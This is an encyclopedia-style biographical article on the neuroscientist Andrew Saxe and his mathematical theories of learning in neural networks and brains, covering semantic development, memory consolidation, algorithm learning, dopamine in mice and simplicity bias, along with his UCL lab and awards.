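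Psychologists have reported similar patterns in children, who generally distinguish animals from plants before they distinguish kinds of flower. A child's knowledge can change little for long periods and then reorganise abruptly. Before it does, children may hold false beliefs that nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. Children also generalise more narrowly as they get older. A young child who hears that canaries are warm-blooded may assume the same of the canary's distant relatives, while an older child may assume it only of close ones. The network also generalises more narrowly as it learns, because it extends a new property to items that produce similar activity in the hidden layer, and early in training all the items do.

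These matches concern the order and shape of development; the paper did not fit the ages at which children learn particular things. McClelland and Timothy Rogers had already produced many of the same effects in 2004 by simulating nonlinear networks, so the paper's advance was to prove why they occur. The proof also bears on an older dispute. Some theories of concepts hold that a child needs a theory of the subject, or a list of possible structures such as trees and rings, before learning can begin. The linear network learned trees, rings, grids and clusters without such a list, which shows that a learner does not need one, though children may still have one.

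The theory fits one well-known finding less easily. People learn and use middle-level names such as "bird" faster than broader names like "animal" or narrower ones like "robin", but with simple tree-shaped data the theory always favours the broadest category. Saxe and colleagues pointed out that the naming studies usually involve older children. They also showed that the middle level gains the advantage if its categories differ enough from one another. Testing this would require measuring how similar the things in children's surroundings are.

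"A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks" says that the phenomena its linear network captures "barely scratch the surface of semantic cognition". Such a network cannot adjust its response to context, work out causes or keep track of who did what to whom. It also doesn't explain how people reason about other minds or how knowledge breaks down in dementia. The main analysis assumes that perceptual resemblance has little influence, so that a canary looks no more like a robin than like an oak.

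### What can neural networks tell us about brains?

By 2020 some neuroscientists wanted to build theories by choosing a network's architecture, its learning rule and the objective it should optimise, then training it and studying what emerged, rather than by guessing what particular neurons are for. Saxe was a co-author of one such proposal, Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues' *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*. He gave his own fullest statement on the subject in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* (2020), written with Summerfield and Stephanie Nelli, also of Oxford. The three welcomed the approach but argued that it gave neuroscientists very little guidance on what to test. At worst, they thought, it would turn theoretical neuroscience into a copy of AI research and discard decades of knowledge about real brains.

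They also thought that researchers had overstated the resemblance between networks and brains. The best image-recognition networks could account for about 60 per cent of the variation in neurons' responses in a high-level visual area of the monkey brain, but networks that were much worse at recognising images accounted for only about 5 per cent less. Training a network improved its predictions of brain-scan responses in most visual areas by only 5 to 10 per cent over random weights. A good match may therefore depend as much on a network's architecture as on what it has learned. Behaviour also differs, as some networks confused dogs with guitars, which people and monkeys easily tell apart.

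Saxe and colleagues recommended studying simplified networks whose learning can be worked out mathematically, and running experiments that track changes during learning. Their main example was Saxe's doctoral model of perceptual learning, whose predictions they compared with those of other learning rules. In that model, gradient descent changes the most informative neurons and the higher stages most. A simple Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together, predicts the largest changes in the most active neurons. Under one form of predictive coding, in which higher stages send negative feedback to lower ones, the lower stages should change more. Researchers can look for these differences with brain imaging. A variant called contrastive Hebbian learning also predicts more change at higher stages, so no single measurement would identify the learning rule,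 but several together could rule out many candidates.

The article applied the same approach to how people learn one task after another. A network that learns task A and then task B often loses the ability to do A, because training on B moves the weights away from values that worked for A. Mixing the two tasks during training prevents this. But in one experiment, people who learned to sort pictures of trees by leafiness and by branchiness did better on a later mixed test if they had practised one rule at a time than if they had practised both together. The authors suggested that the brain may keep tasks apart by storing them in different patterns of activity, and listed several mechanisms that could do this.

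When a network keeps tasks apart, it loses a benefit of shared representations, which can let what it learns on one task help with another. In a 2017 conference paper with Jonathan Cohen's group, Saxe studied the resulting trade-off between how efficiently a network learns and how many tasks it can perform at once. In 2018, he published a method with Benjamin Rosman and Adam Earle for discovering the smaller tasks that make up a larger one.

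Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield acknowledged that results from such simplified models might not carry over to real brains. They argued that a solvable model makes specific predictions that an experiment can refute, whereas a full-sized network may match the data without anyone understanding why. The perceptual learning example partly supports them, because its main effects also appear in nonlinear networks, but experiments to compare learning rules had only been proposed.

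## Professor and group leader at UCL (2021 to 2026)

In June 2021 UCL announced Saxe's appointment as joint group leader at the Gatsby Unit, its centre for theory, and the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre (SWC), its experimental institute. In the SWC's announcement, Saxe said that the "rich feedback loops between theory and experiment" possible at the two institutes drew him there. He hoped that with new experimental methods, careful theory and a lot of luck, researchers might start to reduce neuroscience to systematic quantitative principles. Maneesh Sahani, the director of the Gatsby Unit, expected him to bring the two institutes closer together.

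UCL announcements listed Saxe as an Associate Professor in 2022 and early 2023, and as a Professorial Research Fellow in April 2024 and February 2025. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's staff profile now lists him as Professor of Theoretical Neuroscience and Machine Learning.

### The Theory of Learning Lab

Saxe's group has three lines of research, according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's page on the lab. It studies learning in networks that, like the brain, have feedback and sideways connections as well as connections from one layer up to the next. It also studies how existing knowledge changes later learning, which is relevant to the best order for teaching things. Finally, it studies how nonlinear networks learn when they must respond differently to the same input in different contexts.

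The last two directions address gaps in his doctoral theory, whose networks started with almost no knowledge and could not take context into account. A 2022 paper with Lukas Braun, Clémentine Dominé and James Fitzgerald, listed in ML Anthology's *Saxe, Andrew*, gives exact solutions for linear networks with prior knowledge. Another 2022 paper, with Shagun Sodhani and Sam Lewallen, covers gated networks, in which context switches pathways on and off. Since 2023 Saxe has also published on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. According to ML Anthology's *Saxe, Andrew M*, Aaditya Singh is his most frequent co-author on that subject, and Stefano Sarao Mannelli and Devon Jarvis have each written several other papers with him.

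In March 2026 the lab's page listed two senior research fellows, Tyler Boyd-Meredith and Rachel Swanson, and three PhD students, Cristofer Holobetz, Jin Hwa Lee and Nishil Patel. The list probably leaves out some people based at the Gatsby Unit, since it doesn't include Yedi Zhang or Loek van Rossem, who both gave the unit as their affiliation on 2025 papers with Saxe.

Samuel Liebana, first author of a mouse study that Saxe co-wrote, won a Wellcome Early-Career Award in 2026 for research on how natural and artificial brains learn. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Dr Samuel Liebana granted Wellcome Early-Career Award* links him to the Saxe Lab and the Erlich Lab.

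### Grants and prizes

Saxe's largest award at UCL is a Schmidt Science Polymaths Award, worth $2.5 million over five years. He was one of ten winners in 2022. The programme backs recently tenured professors who want to try risky ideas outside their own discipline. Saxe planned to spend the money on students, postdoctoral researchers and experiments in his own lab, so that the lab could test its theories more quickly, according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Joint SWC/GCNU Group Leader awarded Schmidt Science Polymaths Award* (2022).

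In 2024 the Human Frontier Science Program gave Saxe and three partners $1.5 million over three years to study how groups of people solve problems together. The physicist Miguel Ruiz-Garcia in Madrid leads the project, and the other partners are the physicist Erin Teich at Wellesley College and the psychologist Markus Spitzer at Halle-Wittenberg. Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Emergence of collective intelligence collaboration awarded research grant* (2024) describes plans to have groups play games while the researchers replace players, add predators or vary the mix of abilities. The team will then model the players' behaviour with methods from AI, neuroscience and physics. The funder favours teams that have never worked together and have no preliminary data.

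Saxe was a finalist in life sciences for the Blavatnik Awards for Young Scientists in the UK in 2023 and 2025. The awards go to researchers aged 42 or under. In 2025 the jury chose nine finalists from 94 nominees, according to Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Professor Andrew Saxe announced as a 2025 Blavatnik Awards in the UK* (2025). Three laureates from among the nine were to receive £100,000 each, and the other six finalists £30,000 each.

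### Which memories should the brain move?

A new memory of an event depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. Over time, some memories come to rely on the neocortex instead, a process called systems consolidation. A growing number of experiments suggest that other memories depend on the hippocampus permanently, contrary to the standard theory that all memories eventually consolidate. In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) proposed that some memories remain dependent on the hippocampus because moving every memory to the neocortex would make it overfit.

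Their model has three networks. The "teacher" represents the environment, the "student" represents the neocortex and the "notebook" represents the hippocampus. The teacher turns 100 input numbers into one output and adds random noise. The notebook stores 100 of these input-output pairs, each after a single exposure, and replays them at random. The student learns from the replays by gradient descent. The signal-to-noise ratio, *R*, measures how predictable the environment is. It is the variance of the teacher's weights divided by the variance of its noise.

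Each replay repeats the noise in a memory along with the signal. When the teacher was noiseless, more replay always improved the student's predictions about new experiences. With *R* = 4, the predictions improved at first and then got worse, and with *R* = 0.05, replay did more harm than good.

The formula for generalization error from Saxe's Harvard work shows how the best stopping point depends on noise. For a single input pattern with *λ* = 1 and *τ* = 1, the error is lowest at

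*t* = ln(1 + *R*)

when the student has learned a fraction *R*/(1 + *R*) of the pattern. If *R* is 4, training should stop at about 1.6, with 80 per cent learned. If *R* is 0.05, it should stop almost at once, with about 5 per cent learned. Without noise there is no reason to stop.

Sun and colleagues proposed that the brain consolidates a memory only to the extent that doing so improves its predictions. They give the example of a girl who spends a day at a lake with her father. Her neocortex should learn that strawberries taste sweet, but not that her father's shirt was the same colour as the strawberries. She may still remember the shirt using her hippocampus. Even an arbitrary fact, such as the name of France's capital, should move to the neocortex, because it is reliably true and therefore predictable.

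This could explain why damage to the hippocampus has varied effects. The damage sometimes impairs recent memories most, sometimes impairs old and recent ones equally, and sometimes spares both. The standard theory predicts that recent memories are always impaired most, whereas in the new theory the pattern depends on how predictable the remembered experiences were and how much the neocortex had already learned.

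The paper contains no new experimental data, and the authors call the match with past experiments "inconclusive" because nobody yet knows how to measure the predictability of an arbitrary experiment. An unmeasured, flexible quantity can fit many results, so experiments that deliberately vary predictability would test the theory much better. The theory also leaves open how the brain would regulate consolidation. One method that worked in the simulations was to reserve some memories only for checking the student's predictions, but the authors doubt that the brain does this. If the brain judges predictability by a cruder rule, such as how often something happens, it may consolidate the wrong things.

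### From ten digits to ten thousand

The student in that model had to predict new cases of the same kind as those it had learned from. Sometimes a network also handles inputs far outside its training data. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied an extreme example in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*. The task is to read a string of zeros and ones and report its parity, meaning whether the number of ones is even or odd.

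They used a recurrent network, which reads one digit at a time and carries its hidden activity forward to the next step. It had 100 hidden units, and they trained it only on the 2,046 possible strings of up to ten digits. With suitable training, it also gave correct answers for strings of up to 10,000 digits, the longest tested.

To find out what had happened, van Rossem and Saxe treated each distinct pattern of hidden activity as a "state" and tracked the states during training. The network first developed a separate state for each training string, in effect memorizing them. States then began to merge, until every new digit led from one existing state to another. The network had become a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Extra digits could no longer lead to an unfamiliar state, so the network handled strings of any length.

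States merge because similar hidden activity produces similar outputs. Suppose two strings need the same answers whatever digits come next, and the network already gets one of them right. Moving the other string's activity closer to it then reduces the error. In a simplified model of two nearby states, the squared distance between them after training is

*D* = *A*/2 + √(*A*²/4 + *B*²)

Here *B* measures how much the correct answers for the two strings differ, and *A* depends on the starting weights and the amount of training data. If the answers always agree, *B* is 0, and any negative *A* gives *D* = 0, so the states merge. If *A* is −2 and *B* is 1, *D* is about 0.41 and the states stay apart. Small starting weights and plenty of data make *A* negative. This fits the experiments, in which accuracy on 100-digit strings jumped from chance to perfect once the starting weights were small enough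 and there was enough data. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged in the trained network agreed on every future answer.

The final automaton had far more than the two states the task needs, though a standard procedure could reduce it to two. Van Rossem and Saxe concluded that different animals might likewise learn different but equivalent versions of the same algorithm, which would make their brain activity harder to compare.

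Their explanation considers only pairs of nearby states and ignores many other influences on training. It worked for other tasks that a finite automaton can solve. It applies less well to transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, which do not fully learn parity for inputs of arbitrary length. In a small transformer trained on a different task, they found merging in the attention patterns, which control how the network combines parts of its input, but not in the hidden activity. They note that a model can appear to generalize and then fail far from its training data, which matters for using it safely.

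### Individual learning in mice

Saxe's theory had long predicted that layered networks learn in stages. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere and colleagues, 2025) looked for such stages in mice. Saxe was a co-author, and Armin Lak of Oxford was the lead contact.

A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. On some trials the screen stayed blank and the reward was random. The mice faced the full task from the first day, without the easy version that trainers often use to start animals. Thirty of the 40 mice reached at least 70 per cent accuracy, typically after 19 days and about 3,400 trials.

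Most mice first developed a preference for turning one way, regardless of the pattern. This preference predicted the strategy they used weeks later. A mouse that had favoured the right tended to learn to turn right for a pattern on the right and left otherwise. It could ignore patterns on the left and still choose correctly, because a pattern that was not on the right had to be on the left. Other mice learned to use patterns on both sides, and the two groups became about equally accurate.

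The team also recorded dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in learning actions. Researchers often interpret dopamine there as a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In mice that used only the right-hand pattern, dopamine rose when that pattern appeared but not when the left-hand one did. After a correct left turn, the reward still produced a large response, as an unexpected reward would, even though these mice usually got such trials right. The signal therefore reflected only what the mouse had learned about the patterns it used, not what it could infer from their absence.

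The researchers therefore predicted that extra dopamine would change only those associations, and tested this by controlling dopamine release with light. In one-sided mice, a burst of dopamine after wrong choices reduced accuracy only for the pattern the mouse relied on, while extra water after wrong choices affected the other trials too. When the team suppressed dopamine release throughout training in five other mice, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent. These interventions are stronger evidence than the recordings, which could not distinguish between one overall error signal and several partial ones.

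To explain the paths, the team built a small network with two layers of adjustable weights. The network has saddle points, where the slope of the error is zero although the error could still fall, like the flat middle of a mountain pass. Learning slows down near these points. One example is *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 0 in the chain of two weights from Saxe's doctoral work.

The model starts near a saddle point where all the weights are zero. If it happens to earn more rewards on the right, it begins to turn mostly right and soon learns that the right-hand pattern predicts a reward there. It also learns that turning right without the pattern often fails, so it starts to turn left when the pattern is missing. It then stays for a while near another saddle point, which corresponds to this one-sided strategy. Runs that stalled near early saddle points resembled the mice that never learned. A model with a single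 layer of weights produced only balanced learners, without the early plateau.

A fully connected deep network could not reproduce the results, but one with separate pathways for the patterns and for everything else could. The findings therefore support a particular kind of layered circuit more than deep networks in general. The authors acknowledge that starting with the full task may have encouraged one-sided strategies. They could follow changes only over hundreds of trials, and they did not measure dopamine in several other regions that receive it. *Dopamine as a teaching signal*, a 2025 commentary on the study, presents the work as building on the classical view of dopamine by giving dopamine a broader role in long-term learning.

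### Why do networks learn simple solutions first?

Similar plateaus appear in many kinds of artificial network, and the solutions usually become more complex from one stage to the next. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) proposed a common explanation in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, which they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They define a simple solution as one that the same type of network could produce with few units. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a filter in an image-processing network, or an attention head, which a transformer uses to relate parts of its input to each other.

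Their argument begins with a small network that has learned as much as it can. They replace one of its units with two that have the same incoming weights, and divide the original outgoing weight between them. The output doesn't change and the slopes remain zero, so this is also a resting point for the larger network. But the larger network could usually do better, so this point is generally a saddle point. Learning in a large network can therefore stall at the best solutions of smaller ones.

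Zhang and colleagues also showed that two units with identical weights receive identical corrections during training, so they stay identical and the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. If training leaves a saddle point along a path where the network comes to behave as if it had just one more unit, it approaches the best solution for a network of that size and stalls again.

They found two reasons why training might follow such a path. In linear networks, the cause is the strengths of the modes. The weights at first grow exponentially, and fastest along the strongest mode, as in Saxe's doctoral work. All the hidden units therefore align with that mode and act together like a single unit.

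Some other networks, including a simplified form of attention, instead amplify differences between units. A basic version of this process is d*v*/d*t* = *v*², with the solution

*v*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*v*₀ − *t*)

If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the first reaches 1 at *t* = 99, when the second is still at about 0.08. In a linear network, where growth is exponential, the second would be at 0.9 when the first reached 1.

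The authors tested the two mechanisms' different predictions in simulations. Adding units hardly changed how fast the linear network learned, but it shortened the plateaus in the attention model, because with more random starting values, the leading ones lie closer together. Giving all the modes equal strength removed all but the first plateau in the linear network, while the attention model kept its later plateaus.

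Saxe reported a resemblance between learning curves in 2013, but the new work better answers the old objection that real networks are nonlinear, because it identifies which nonlinear networks should learn in stages and which should not. Networks with the tanh function start out like linear ones, as in the 2013 simulations, but do not necessarily go on to move from saddle to saddle. Large random starting weights also generally prevent learning in stages. The detailed analysis of training covers only networks with two layers of weights, and the claim that training stays near the right paths rests partly on heuristic arguments. For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues offer simulations and a conjecture.

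### Public statements on AI and learning

Saxe has argued for using mathematics to understand AI systems that people often treat as black boxes. "Simulations study specific cases, whereas a mathematical approach can identify general principles," he said in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Associate Professor Andrew Saxe named a 2023 Blavatnik Awards in the UK* (2023). In his recent work, he uses mathematics to explain why a network should behave in a certain way and simulations to test whether it still does when the simplifying assumptions fail.

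He also sees AI as a tool for neuroscience. When he won the Schmidt award, he said that AI and experimental methods had both made huge leaps and that he wanted to combine them to understand how people learn. In 2021 he suggested that this could be the century of neuroscience, as the last was arguably the century of physics. In 2025 he said that mathematical rules shared by machines and living creatures "could have transformative impacts on society". UCL's 2023 announcement listed better AI systems, better teaching and better treatment after a stroke as possible benefits, but these remain hopes. Saxe does not discuss AI risk or safety in his comments in the UCL announcements.

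In March 2025 he was the guest on a 25-minute episode of the podcast *Instant Genius*. According to the episode description in Metacast's *How AI is helping us to understand how our brains learn* (2025), he discussed how his lab uses AI to model the brain, what this has revealed about learning and what the next decade might bring.
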